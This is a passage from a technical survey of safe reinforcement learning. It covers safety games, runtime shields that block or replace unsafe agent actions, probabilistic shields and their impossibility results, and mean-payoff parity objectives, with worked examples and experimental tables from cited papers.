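A winning strategy never uses a deleted action. Every deleted action has an outcome that leads to a crash or to a marked state. From a marked state, whatever the driver does, some outcome leads to a crash or to a state marked in an earlier round. After at most two such turns, no earlier rounds are left and the car crashes. A strategy that uses a deleted action therefore has a run that violates the specification. Conversely, any strategy that uses only the remaining actions stays in the winning region forever and never crashes.

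The strategies available in the reduced game are therefore exactly the winning strategies of the original game. In the notation used earlier, with $\Sigma_{\text{reduced}}$ for the strategies in the reduced game,

$$\sup_{\sigma \in \Sigma_{\text{reduced}}} J(\sigma) \;=\; \sup_{\sigma \in \Sigma_{\text{win}}} J(\sigma).$$

A learner that finds the best strategy in the reduced game earns the highest reward that any winning strategy can. If the game is finite and rewards are discounted, a best strategy exists and needs no memory beyond the current state (or the current state of the product, if an automaton tracks the specification). The endless postponement in the two-state game therefore can't arise with a safety specification.

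This argument holds whether an opponent or chance decides if the car slides. Sure and almost-sure satisfaction coincide for safety specifications, so the designer needs to know which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are.

The method can lose reward when the specification goes beyond safety. Bernet and colleagues proved that a game has a largest winning strategy only if it is essentially a safety game, in which staying inside the winning region is enough to win. In the two-state game, where a robot earns 10 per step until it moves to $s_1$, both states belong to the winning region, but a robot that stays in $s_0$ for ever loses. A strategy that allowed the robot to leave at any step would also allow it never to leave, because it would never forbid staying one more step. Every permissive strategy therefore has to leave out some winning ones. The only memoryless winning strategy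 that doesn't randomise is to leave at once, and a permissive strategy that allows nothing else earns 10, while other winning strategies can earn arbitrarily close to 100. Wen and colleagues lost some reward for this reason when they gave their robots goals to visit repeatedly.

### What the first stage costs

Solving a safety game takes time proportional to the number of states and moves, because the program never has to delete the same move twice. Wen and colleagues show that the time is linear in the number of moves and in the length of the formula when the specification restricts only the initial state and each single step, such as "the robots are never in the same cell".

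Solving the game can take far longer for general formulas, even when they express safety. The worst-case time is doubly exponential in the formula's length $n$, so it can grow like $2^{2^n}$, which is 65,536 for $n = 4$ and over four billion for $n = 5$. Many formulas take far less time than the worst case, but a designer using this method has good reason to keep the specification simple.

The game can also be too large to solve, even with a linear-time algorithm. On a 10-by-10 grid, adding a third robot that takes turns with the other two multiplies the number of states by 150.

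### The two robots again

Wen and colleagues tested the two-stage method on their collision game, with its reward for diagonal positions. They ran it on a laptop for six sizes of grid:

| Grid | States after deletion | First stage | Learning | Learning steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 120 | 0.1 s | 4 s | 90,000 |
| 4 by 4 | 432 | 0.2 s | 16 s | 320,000 |
| 5 by 5 | 1,120 | 2.2 s | 43 s | 850,000 |
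| 6 by 6 | 2,400 | 19 s | 89 s | 1.8 million |
| 8 by 8 | 7,840 | 30 s | 306 s | 6.1 million |
| 10 by 10 | 19,440 | 300 s | 772 s | 15.6 million |

Learning time rose about 180-fold from the smallest grid to the largest, roughly in proportion to the number of states. The time for the first stage rose 3,000-fold, probably in part because the formula has a clause for every cell and so gets longer as the grid grows. Even so, on the largest grid the first stage took less than half as long as learning.

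For the second stage, Wen and colleagues used maximin-Q learning, a variant of Q-learning that assumes the other robot always makes the move that is worst for the controlled robot. Like Q-learning, it has to keep trying every available action, but in the reduced game the robot can do so without colliding.

On the 4-by-4 grid, the learned scores settled at four values, 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29, depending on the starting position. If the robot has to make $k$ moves without reward before it can first reach a diagonal position, then with a discount factor of 0.9 no strategy can score more than

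$$\frac{0.9^{k}}{1-0.9} \;=\; 10 \cdot 0.9^{k}.$$

For $k$ from 0 to 3 this gives exactly the four learned values, so the learned strategy was optimal. Wen and colleagues could check this because they had chosen the reward themselves and could work out the best score. Someone who didn't know the reward would have to rely on the theorem and on the learner having run for long enough.

All of these games are small enough for a table with an entry for every state and action. Larger problems need a neural network or some other approximation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) notes that the two-stage method doesn't work with such approximations.

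### From circuits to learning agents

The alternative is a shield, a separate component that checks an agent's actions while the system runs. The idea comes from hardware design, where Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues wanted to guarantee a few critical properties of circuits that were too complicated to verify in full (*Shield Synthesis*, 2015).

The main example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never have a green light together, both lights must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. The shield sits between the controller and the lights, passing on correct signals and immediately changing wrong ones. Some earlier enforcement methods halted a program when it broke a rule, which would not work here because a traffic light always has to show something.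 For these three rules, a program took a fraction of a second to build a shield with only five memory cells and 41 logic gates.

Bloem and colleagues also wanted the shield to change the controller's output as little as possible, since the controller may have good qualities that nobody wrote into the specification. If the controller outputs two green lights while the farm road has green, the shield can turn one light red or both, but it can't determine which of these the controller should have output. Their shield tracks both possibilities and uses the controller's next signals to decide between them.

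Alshiekh and colleagues attached such a component to a reinforcement learning agent. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions at each step. A shield placed after the agent lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, explain how to turn either kind into the other. The designer can get the list by collecting the actions that a replacing shield would leave unchanged. To turn a shield that lists actions into one that replaces them, the designer must add a rule for choosing the replacement.

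The shield still comes from solving a safety game, but this game can be much simpler than the agent's learning environment. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The inlet valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second when open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out of the tank. After each switch, the valve has to keep its new setting for three seconds. The agent's task is to save energy, but nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

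Computing the shield doesn't require this information either. Its game has 602 states, and the solution contains two limits that are easy to check by hand. If the valve opens at 93 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow bring the level to 99, so the shield blocks opening at any higher level. If the valve closes at 4 litres, three seconds of outflow leave 1 litre, so the shield blocks closing at any lower level. Between these limits, the agent can open or close the valve whenever the three-second rule allows.

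Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible given the simplified model, meaning that every blocked action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. The real environment may be less dangerous than the model allows. If the inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres per second, the agent could safely open the valve at 95 litres, but the shield would still prevent it. The agent is therefore limited to strategies that are safe in every environment the model allows, and the best of these may earn less reward than the best strategy that is safe in the real environment.

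### Does a shield slow learning down?

In theory, a shield doesn't stop an agent from learning. The shield and the environment together form another MDP, so any algorithm that converges on MDPs also converges on this one. Alshiekh and colleagues add that the agent must in general be able to observe the shield's internal state, and that the rule for replacing unsafe actions must stay the same.

They compared agents with and without a shield on four kinds of task:

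| Task | What the shield enforced | Effect of the shield on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Robot visiting coloured areas on a grid, two layouts | No crashes into walls or a moving opponent; in one layout, no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | Mostly faster |
| Car driving round a block | No crashes into walls | Faster |
| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not without divers while there is plenty left | No change |
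| Water tank | No overflow, no running dry, no early switching | Faster, with an optimal strategy either way |

The car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, whereas the one with a shield never crashed. Building the shields took at most two seconds in the tasks for which Alshiekh and colleagues give a time. A shield may need little information. The car's position and heading vary almost continuously, and the agent used a neural network to handle them, but the driving shield's only input was which side of the car had a wall within 60 pixels.

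A shield might speed up learning because it leaves the agent fewer options to explore. In the braking game, it removes 39 of the 100 combinations of a state and a new speed. The car on the block also had to restart after each crash, which a shielded car never has to do. And when the shield overrules a choice, the program can learn about both the rejected action and the executed one in a single step.

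On the larger grid, the agent found the best path only when it submitted a ranking of three actions, the shield executed the first safe one, and the agent received no penalty for rejected actions. When the agent proposed only one action per step, or was penalised for rejected actions, it settled on a worse path.

A shield could also slow learning down. If it often replaces the agent's choices with the same safe action, the agent sees little else. A complicated specification also gives the shield many internal states, all of which the agent has to learn about. Neither problem was serious in these four tasks, but the tasks are small. The comparison also somewhat favours the shield, because the agents without one lost points for every violation in the grid and driving tasks, so part of the difference in reward is the penalties themselves. The experiments are good evidence that a shield needn't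 add much learning time, and weaker evidence that it usually reduces it.

### Adding a shield late, or taking it away

A shield placed after the agent also works on an agent that has finished training. The guarantee from then on is the same, but the agent may have broken the specification many times during training, and its reward can drop sharply when the shield is added.

The warehouse robot in the earlier example gets a reward of 10 per trip by a forbidden shortcut and 8 by the robot lane, so without a shield it learns to take the shortcut. If the owner adds a shield after training that replaces every attempt at the shortcut with waiting, the robot keeps trying the shortcut and waits forever. It follows the specification but gets no reward. If it had trained with this shield, it would have learned that trying the shortcut only wastes time, and it would have taken the lane for a discounted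 total reward of 80.

In the opposite case, an agent trains with a shield and then runs without one. Its safety depends on what it learned about the actions the shield blocked. Suppose the shield replaces each attempt at the shortcut with a trip down the lane. If the program records the 8 that the robot received as the reward for the shortcut, the robot learns that both choices are worth 80, so it doesn't favour the lane. Without the shield, a robot that breaks ties at random enters the people's area on half of its trips. If the program records a penalty for each rejected attempt, the robot learns to choose the lane.

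With a shield placed before the agent, the robot never tries the shortcut, so its estimate for the shortcut never changes from its starting value. If all estimates start at 0, the robot keeps to the lane after the shield is removed. If they start at 200, a common trick to encourage exploration, it takes the shortcut at the first opportunity. In a neural network, the estimate for an untried action depends on what the network has learned about other actions and states, so it is harder to predict.

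Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a shield placed after the agent has to stay on after training, because even penalising unsafe actions does not guarantee that the final strategy contains none. None of their experiments tested this by switching the shield off after training, but the argument is convincing because the guarantee comes from the shield and does not depend on what the agent has learned.

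### Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk

Recent work applies classical shields to more demanding settings. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields to agents whose observations arrive late and tests them in driving simulators. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) addresses rules about how a vehicle moves as well as where it is, since a car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked but not if it is moving fast. Even a car that stops in time can injure its passengers if it brakes too hard.

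The braking game dealt with speed by making it part of the state. Cano and colleagues derive such quantities from the sequence of positions instead. With one time step per turn and $s_t$ for the position at time $t$, they define

$$\text{speed} = s_t - s_{t-1}, \qquad \text{acceleration} = s_t - 2s_{t-1} + s_{t-2},$$

and jerk, the change in acceleration, in the same way from four positions. A rule about the $k$-th quantity in this series depends on $k+1$ consecutive positions. The most direct approach is therefore to treat each sequence of $k+1$ positions as one state of a larger safety game and solve that.

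Storing the last $k$ positions is enough for a shield, because the next position completes the sequence. Cano and colleagues prove that storing fewer is sometimes not enough. In their proof, the environment gives one of two signals, the controller passes through a corridor of $k-1$ cells that are the same in both cases, and it must then repeat the signal. A controller that stores only the last $k-1$ positions no longer has a record of the signal when it must repeat it.

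The number of possible sequences grows very quickly with $k$. Cano and colleagues limit the growth by solving the rules in order, simpler ones first. If a car can't avoid the wall from a certain position, there is no need to consider speeds there, and if a speed is already losing, there is no need to consider accelerations. This discards no winning sequences, because any sequence that wins under all the rules also wins under the simpler ones.

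They tested three ways of building the shield for a simulated vehicle on a grid with limits of this kind, allowing 60 seconds on a laptop. On a grid of 41 by 41 positions, solving the larger game directly took 39.7 seconds, remembering one position fewer took 1.9 seconds, and solving the rules in order took 1.4 seconds. On a grid of 471 by 121, the first method ran out of time, the second took 48 seconds and the third took 19. On a slightly longer grid with higher speeds, all three ran out of time. Solving in order helps most when the simpler rules eliminate many sequences, but in a few cases it was slightly slower than the second method.

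In the simulations, shields with more rules kept the vehicle away from high speeds and sharp turns but, as one would expect, made it finish later. The vehicle followed a fixed hand-written strategy, however, so these results don't show how much reward a learning agent would lose, or whether it could recover some of it by adapting to the shield.

Heck and colleagues point out that a classical shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation, however small the probability, and may end up blocking most actions. More detailed rules don't change this. In the braking game, suppose a moving car has a one-in-a-million chance of sliding ten extra cells. Every speed above 0 could then end in a crash from any of the 40 states, so the shield would only let the car stand still.

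## Shields that tolerate a small probability of failure

A shield is of little use if it keeps a car parked for ever because driving carries a one-in-a-million chance of a skid. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) also points out that a strategy with no risk may not exist. A designer can instead require that the probability of failure is at most some limit $\nu$, such as 0.01.

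Jansen and colleagues proposed the δ-shield, which compares each action with the safest one available. For every action $a$, a program calculates $r(a)$, the probability of failure if the agent takes $a$ and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows $a$ if

$$\delta \cdot r(a) \;\le\; \min_{a'} r(a').$$

The shield allows only the safest actions when $\delta = 1$ and every action when $\delta = 0$. When $\delta = 0.5$, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one, so if the safest action carries a 2% risk, the agent may take actions with a risk of up to 4%.

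A δ-shield limits an action's risk to a multiple of the lowest available risk, so if the lowest risk is zero, the limit is zero too. A parked car can stay parked at no risk, so a δ-shield with any $\delta$ above 0 still blocks all other speeds. Heck and colleagues therefore also tested an additive version, which allows an action if its risk exceeds the lowest risk by no more than a fixed amount.

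Jansen and colleagues tried their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. They first learned how the ghosts move from smaller mazes. Because the dots don't affect safety, the program could ignore them, which cut the model of one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². It then calculated the risk of each move over the next ten steps only. The results are averages over 300 games played during training:

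| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without | Games won with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 by 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 by 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 by 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 by 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, partly because the player loses 500 points when caught, so playing safely usually also earns more reward. The shielded learner also benefited from a model of the ghosts, which the unshielded learner lacked. But a game ends only when the player eats every dot or a ghost catches it, and even with the shield, the ghosts won 16% of games in the smallest maze and nearly all games in the largest. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead is not enough to avoid being surrounded.

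### Small risks that add up

The δ-shield has a more basic weakness than its short horizon. The risk $r(a)$ is accurate only if the agent acts as safely as possible after $a$, but the shield lets it take another risk at the next step. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may lead to failure with high probability.

An example from Heck and colleagues shows how this happens. Suppose a robot has to pass three junctions with at most a 0.2 probability of crashing. At each of the first two, it can take a safe path or a risky one, where it crashes with probability 0.1. The third has only one path, which also carries a 0.1 probability of a crash.

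| Risky paths taken | Probability of a crash | Within the limit of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | yes |
| One | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 | yes |
| Both | 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 | no |

At either junction, the risky path has a risk of 0.19 and the safe path 0.1, assuming safe behaviour afterwards. The δ-shield makes the same comparison both times, so it either allows both risky paths or blocks both. The additive version has the same problem. With ten optional risks instead of two, a robot that took them all would crash with a probability of about 0.69, even though each comparison would still be 0.19 against 0.1.

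A shield that stores the robot's earlier choices can do better. It allows the risky path at the second junction only if the robot took the safe path at the first. For a robot that doesn't randomise, this rule permits exactly the strategies within the limit. Classical shields don't need this record, because they forbid any action that could lead to a violation, whatever the robot did before.

### Why no shield can do everything

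Memory solves the problem of the three junctions, but it isn't enough in general. Heck and colleagues define two properties that a designer would like a shield to have:

- **Strong safety.** Whatever strategy the agent proposes, the strategy that results from the shield's corrections fails with probability at most $\nu$.
- **Strong permissiveness.** If a strategy already fails with probability at most $\nu$, the shield never changes any of its choices.

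The classical shield has both properties when $\nu = 0$. Heck and colleagues prove that for every $\nu$ strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with five states and no loops in which no shield has both.

In the MDP for $\nu = 0.5$, a robot starts in a hall and moves to the east room or the west room with probability 1/2 each. In either room it can do an ordinary job, which ends safely, or a lucrative one, which always wrecks it. The hall, the two rooms and the two outcomes make five states. If the robot's policy is to take the lucrative job only in the east room, or only in the west room, it is wrecked with probability 0.5, which is within the limit. If its policy is to take the lucrative job in both rooms, it is certain to be wrecked.

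Suppose some shield has both properties, and the robot follows the reckless strategy of taking the lucrative job in both rooms. When the robot ends up in the east room by chance and proposes the lucrative job, there are two possibilities.

- **The shield changes the choice.** A robot that takes the lucrative job only in the east room would have exactly the same history and make the same proposal, so the shield changes its choice too. But that robot's strategy is within the limit, so the shield isn't permissive.
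- **The shield allows the choice.** To keep the reckless strategy within the limit, it must then change the robot's choice in the west room. But a robot that takes the lucrative job only in the west room would have the same history there and make the same proposal. The shield changes its choice too, although its strategy is also within the limit, so again the shield isn't permissive.

Whether the lucrative job is acceptable in the east room depends on what the robot would have done in the west room. The shield can't determine this because it receives only one run at a time, while the probability of failure depends on all possible runs. A longer memory doesn't help, because the missing information is about something that never happened. The problem disappears when the limit is zero, because any run that ends in failure then breaks the specification, whatever happens in the others.

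The same argument works for limits well below 0.5, such as 0.01. Suppose the robot is wrecked in the hall with probability 0.005, reaches each room with probability 0.005, and otherwise finishes safely. Taking the lucrative job in one room brings the total probability of being wrecked to exactly 0.01, and taking it in both brings it to 0.015.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

The shield has no information about what the agent would do on other branches, so one option is to assume how it would act there. Heck and colleagues assume for their optimistic shield that the agent would act as safely as possible, and for their pessimistic shield that it would act as dangerously as possible.

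Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of failure from state $s$, and $Q_{\min}(s,d)$ the probability if the agent makes choice $d$ in $s$ and then acts as safely as possible. A choice may be a single action or a random draw among several. The optimistic shield adds up the incurred risk along the run,

$$\sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k, d_{k+1}) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big),$$

where $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the run up to step $k$. It allows the agent's choice as long as this sum, including the new choice, is at most $\nu - V_{\min}(s_0)$. After that, it permits only the safest actions.

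The pessimistic shield measures how much safer the agent has been than the most dangerous strategy. With $V_{\max}$ and $Q_{\max}$ for the corresponding highest probabilities, the incurred safety is

$$\sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(V_{\max}(s_k) - Q_{\max}(s_k, d_{k+1})\big).$$

The pessimistic shield permits only the safest actions until this sum reaches $V_{\max}(s_0) - \nu$.

Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin at the first of the three junctions to choose between the safe and the risky path. If it then behaves as safely as possible, its crash probability is 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145, which is 0.045 above the lowest possible value of 0.1. This incurred risk is within the allowance of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the optimistic shield allows the coin toss. If the robot instead behaves as dangerously as possible after the toss, its crash probability is 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305, which is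 0.0405 below the highest possible value of 0.271. The pessimistic shield requires this incurred safety to be at least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071, so it blocks the coin toss.

Each shield has one of the two strong properties. The optimistic shield never interferes with a strategy that is within the limit, but it ensures only that the choices on any single run are consistent with some such strategy. The paper's conclusion lists it among the shields that guarantee safety, which is more than the theorem supports. The pessimistic shield keeps every strategy within the limit, but it may block one that was already within it.

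In the game with two rooms, the optimistic shield gives no protection. The lucrative job in either room has an incurred risk of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which equals the limit, so the shield permits it in both rooms and the reckless robot is certain to be wrecked. A lower limit doesn't prevent this. With a hundred equally likely rooms and a limit of 1%, each lucrative job has an incurred risk of 0.01, and the shield permits all hundred. The pessimistic shield, by contrast, permits only ordinary jobs.

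### Saturated shields

A shield can be less strict than the pessimistic one and still be safe. In the game with two rooms, it could allow the lucrative job in the east room and always block it in the west room. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if allowing any further strategy would make it unsafe.

There are usually many saturated shields. For any $p$ between 0 and 1, a shield could let the robot choose the lucrative job with probability up to $p$ in the east room and up to $1-p$ in the west room. The worst strategy it allows fails with probability $0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$, which is exactly the limit. Each value of $p$ gives a different saturated shield, and none of them allows everything that another does. A designer cannot combine two of them either. A shield that allowed both "lucrative job only in the east" and "lucrative job only in the west" would also have to allow the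 reckless strategy, because every history of the reckless strategy is also a history of one of these two.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, and they give a method that gradually approaches one while keeping the shield safe at every step. The method starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then goes through a log of an agent's histories and proposed choices. For each entry, it calculates how likely failure would be if the shield allowed that choice and the agent always made the most dangerous choices available. It adds the permission only if that probability is within the limit.

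The shield depends on the order of the log. If the lucrative job in the east room comes first, the program adds it, which brings the worst case to 0.5. It then rejects the lucrative job in the west room, because adding it would raise the worst case to 1. If the west room comes first, the program adds the west job and rejects the east one.

This offline construction needs a log before the agent starts. The online version begins without one and updates the shield between episodes. It blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, then checks after the episode whether to allow it next time.

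The program waits until an episode ends to update the shield, so that the shield for each episode is fixed before chance decides anything. Suppose it updated the shield immediately instead. If chance sent the reckless robot to the east room, the program would find that allowing the lucrative job there is safe, and the robot would be wrecked. If chance sent the robot to the west room, the program would allow the job there for the same reason, and the robot would also be wrecked. Each of these shields is safe, but the procedure as a whole wrecks the robot every time, because chance determines which permission the program adds.

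### How much the shields interfered

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four simulated tasks: crossing a slippery corridor beside a pit, managing a device's power so that it serves many requests before its battery runs out, and delivering goods by drone in a smaller and a larger area. The models had between 15 and about 87,000 states. The table shows results for agents that maximised reward and ignored safety, at the middle of the three limits tried for each task. Each entry gives the probability of failure and, in brackets, the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

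| Task and limit | No shield | Classical | Additive δ | Optimistic | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 0% (2%) | 0% (2%) | 10.1% (21%) | 10.0% (20%) | 10.0% (20%) |
| Power, 5% | 47.9% | 0% (77%) | 47.9% (100%) | 16.1% (100%) | 4.7% (84%) | 5.0% (85%) |
| Smaller drone area, 5% | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 0.1% (21%) | 23.4% (81%) | 4.9% (25%) | 5.0% (26%) |
| Larger drone area, 5% | 91.2% | 0% (16%) | 0% (16%) | 5.2% (26%) | 5.0% (25%) | 5.0% (26%) |

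The online and offline shields used almost all of the failure probability they were allowed, and in return they interfered less than the classical shield. The gain was large in the corridor, where the agent could make ten times as many of its own choices, but small in the drone tasks. The gain grew as the limit was raised, and at a limit of 20% the offline shield allowed 66% of choices in the smaller drone area and 74% in the larger one.

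The original δ-shield behaved exactly like the classical shield, because every task had a strategy with no risk. The additive version often acted either like the classical shield or like no shield. Its one clear success was in the larger drone area with a limit of 20%, where it allowed 92% of choices with a failure probability of 13.9%, better on both counts than the offline shield. However, the additive version has no guarantee, and this result could only be known by testing it on that agent. The pessimistic shield allowed no more choices than the classical one.

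In the power task, the optimistic shield allowed practically every choice, yet its failure rate was only 16.1%, against 47.9% without a shield. The difference may partly reflect how the rates were measured. Heck and colleagues calculated most of their figures exactly but estimated those for the optimistic and online shields from simulated episodes of 50 steps, which probably end before many failures happen. The optimistic shield's failure rate was also about 16% whether the limit was 1%, 5% or 20%. As in the example of the hundred rooms, each particular run in a task with a lot of chance is so unlikely that its incurred risk stays tiny.

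The constructed shields also interfered with agents that were already safe enough without them. A more cautious agent in the smaller drone area failed only 1.4% of the time without a shield. With a limit of 5%, the offline shield still blocked about 15% of its choices and the online shield about 19%. Some of this blocking may be due to incomplete construction, since a permission applies only to the exact history for which the program added it, and long histories rarely repeat. For an agent that chose actions at random in the same area, a million steps of data gave the offline shield no measurable advantage over the classical one.

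A memoryless shield, which ignores the history, needs less data because each choice it permits in a state is permitted whenever the agent is in that state. With a limit of 20%, it correctly allowed all of a random agent's choices in the power task, while the offline shield allowed 84%. But in the smaller drone area at the same limit, the memoryless shield allowed only 24% of the reward-maximising agent's choices, while the offline shield allowed 66%.

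None of the shields took long to run. On a single processor core, the classical shield handled 2,200 to 2,900 choices per second, including simulation time, and the online shield handled 700 to 1,800. With 200-step episodes, the online shield's slowest rate was about 300 per second. The constructed shields needed up to about 430 megabytes of extra memory, while the others needed at most about 14.

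### What it costs in reward

Heck and colleagues measured interference and didn't report reward, but the two-room game shows how the choice of shield affects reward. Suppose the lucrative job gives a reward of 10 in the east room and 6 in the west room, and ordinary jobs give none.

| Shield | Highest expected reward | Highest probability of being wrecked |
|---|---|---|
| None, or optimistic | 8 | 1 |
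| Saturated, lucrative job only in the east | 5 | 0.5 |
| Saturated, up to half the time in each room | 4 | 0.5 |
| Saturated, lucrative job only in the west | 3 | 0.5 |
| Pessimistic | 0 | 0 |

The best strategy within the limit earns 5. Every safe shield excludes some strategies within the limit, but for any given strategy within the limit, there is a saturated shield that allows it. A designer who knew the rewards could therefore choose the eastern shield, and the agent could still earn 5. But shielding is appealing because the designer can build the shield before knowing the rewards, and without them the choice between east and west is a guess. If the designer guesses wrong, the agent can earn at most 3. A classical shield for a known MDP requires no such guess, because it allows every winning strategy.

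Which actions the online shield permits depends on the order in which the agent proposes them. This can reduce reward if the agent is still learning, since its early proposals are mostly experiments. The shield never withdraws a permission, so it may use up the allowed failure probability on actions that the agent later no longer chooses. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the choices that are added to the shield first.

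*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) starts from a permissive shield and removes actions until the risk is within the limit. A solution always exists, because a shield that makes the agent halt immediately is safe, though useless. Finding the least restrictive safe shield is a hard combinatorial problem, so the program repeatedly removes the action that gives the largest safety gain for the least loss of autonomy. The designer has to define that loss carefully, because if it were just the number of forbidden actions, the solution with the least loss would be to trap the agent at its starting point.

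A shield can allow every strategy within the limit if the agent gives it more information. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds safety information to the state and has the agent learn in this larger MDP, which preserves the best achievable reward when the relevant probabilities are known. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to uncertain probabilities. In this extension, the agent chooses an action and declares how it will allocate its remaining risk budget among the possible next states, and the shield holds it to that declaration. In the hall, a robot with a budget of 0.5 could assign 1 to the east room and 0 to the west room, or the reverse, since both average 0.5. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the shield now has the information about the other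 room that it lacked before. An agent that only outputs actions would first have to learn to make these declarations.

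## Goals that reward tempts an agent to postpone

The shields described so far enforce safety specifications by blocking actions. A robot that must keep returning to its charger needs a different approach, because it may delay the next visit for any finite time but not forever. As in the two-state game, no rule about which actions are allowed at each step can permit every finite delay and still exclude endless delay, so in general no maximally permissive strategy exists.

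The exceptions are specifications that amount to safety once the possible moves are known. Wen and colleagues call these "reactive safety" properties. For example, a robot on a conveyor belt that runs past the charger satisfies F *charger* as long as it doesn't jump off, so a shield only has to block jumping. This doesn't work for a robot that can stand still, because it can put off reaching the charger forever.

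Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, avoid the problem by measuring how much a rule blocks. The designer gives each action a penalty, which the rule incurs whenever it blocks that action, and the most permissive winning rule is the one with the lowest long-run average penalty. Such a rule always exists. For a robot that can stay or leave, it allows both almost all the time and blocks staying less and less often, so the average penalty falls to zero. The rule therefore needs a counter that grows without limit.

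### A two-state game with a way back

The same thing happens to reward if the robot can come back from its goal. Suppose each step in $s_0$ earns 10 and each step in $s_1$ earns 0. From $s_0$ the robot can stay or move to $s_1$, and from $s_1$ it always returns to $s_0$. The specification G F $s_1$ requires the robot to visit $s_1$ infinitely often.

A robot that spends $m$ steps in $s_0$ between visits earns a long-run average of

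$$\frac{10\,m}{m+1},$$

which is 5 for $m = 1$, 9 for $m = 9$ and 9.9 for $m = 99$. No fixed $m$ gives 10. More generally, no finite-memory strategy does. If a robot with $M$ memory states stays in $s_0$ for more than $M$ steps, some memory state must have come up twice, and the robot will then go round the same loop for ever and never leave. Its gaps are therefore at most $M$ steps long. Randomising doesn't help either: a robot that leaves with probability $p$ at each step averages $10/(1+p)$, which is about 9.9 for $p = 0.01$.

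A robot with infinite memory can reach 10 exactly. It stays for one step before the first visit, two before the second, three before the third and so on. After $n$ visits its average is

$$10 \cdot \frac{n+1}{n+3},$$

so 8 after seven visits and 9.8 after 97, and in the long run the average is 10. The robot still visits $s_1$ infinitely often, but the visits become so rare that they cost nothing.

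With discounting, not even infinite memory is enough, because the first visit always costs some reward, as in the original two-state game. The combination of scoring rule, specification and way back determines whether a best winning strategy exists:

| Specification and game | Discounted reward, γ = 0.9 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Visit $s_1$ once, no way back | Approaches 100, never reaches it | 0, whenever the robot leaves |
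| Visit $s_1$ once, with a way back | Approaches 100, never reaches it | 10, with one bit of memory |
| Visit $s_1$ infinitely often | Approaches 100, never reaches it | 10, but only with infinite memory |

An optimal strategy under average reward may not be one that anybody would want. The robot whose gaps between visits to $s_1$ grow by one step each time makes 1,412 visits in its first million steps. A robot that visits only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on makes 19. Both have a long-run average reward of exactly 10, so they are equally good by that measure.

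### Mean-payoff parity games

The returning game is a very small mean-payoff parity game. In these games, a run that satisfies a parity condition scores its long-run average reward, or mean payoff, and a run that violates the condition scores minus infinity. In 2005, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński gave an algorithm for solving these games and showed that the controlled player always has an optimal strategy, even against an opponent.

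Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009) describe that strategy in *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives*. In each round, the player first follows a memoryless strategy that is best for the average reward alone, then plays a strategy for a smaller part of the game, and finally heads for a state with the priority that the parity condition requires. The first phase gets longer each round, so the strategy needs infinite memory. If the designer instead fixes the length of that phase and makes it long enough, the strategy needs only finite memory and comes within any chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best value. In the returning game, $m \ge 10/\varepsilon - 1$ steps are enough, so a margin of 0.1 takes 99 steps.

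With no opponent, the best value under a Büchi condition is easy to compute. The program finds every region in which the agent can get from any state to any other and which contains an accepting state. In each such region that the agent can reach, it finds the cycle with the highest average reward, and the highest of these averages is the value. The cycle doesn't have to pass through the accepting state, and the distance to that state doesn't affect the value. If the trip to the charger and back takes 1,000 steps without reward instead of one, the best average is still 10, but a robot with finite memory now has to stay away for 99,000 steps at a time to average 9.9.

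Infinite memory isn't always necessary. Bloem and colleagues proved that if any finite-memory strategy is optimal, then some memoryless strategy is also optimal. A finite-memory strategy ends up repeating a long cycle made of shorter ones. If one of these gave more reward per step than the long cycle's average, the agent could do better by repeating it for longer and longer stretches, so in an optimal strategy all the shorter cycles have the same average reward. The agent can then keep only a short cycle that satisfies the specification. For instance, if $s_1$ also gave a reward of 10 per step, the robot could simply go back and forth.

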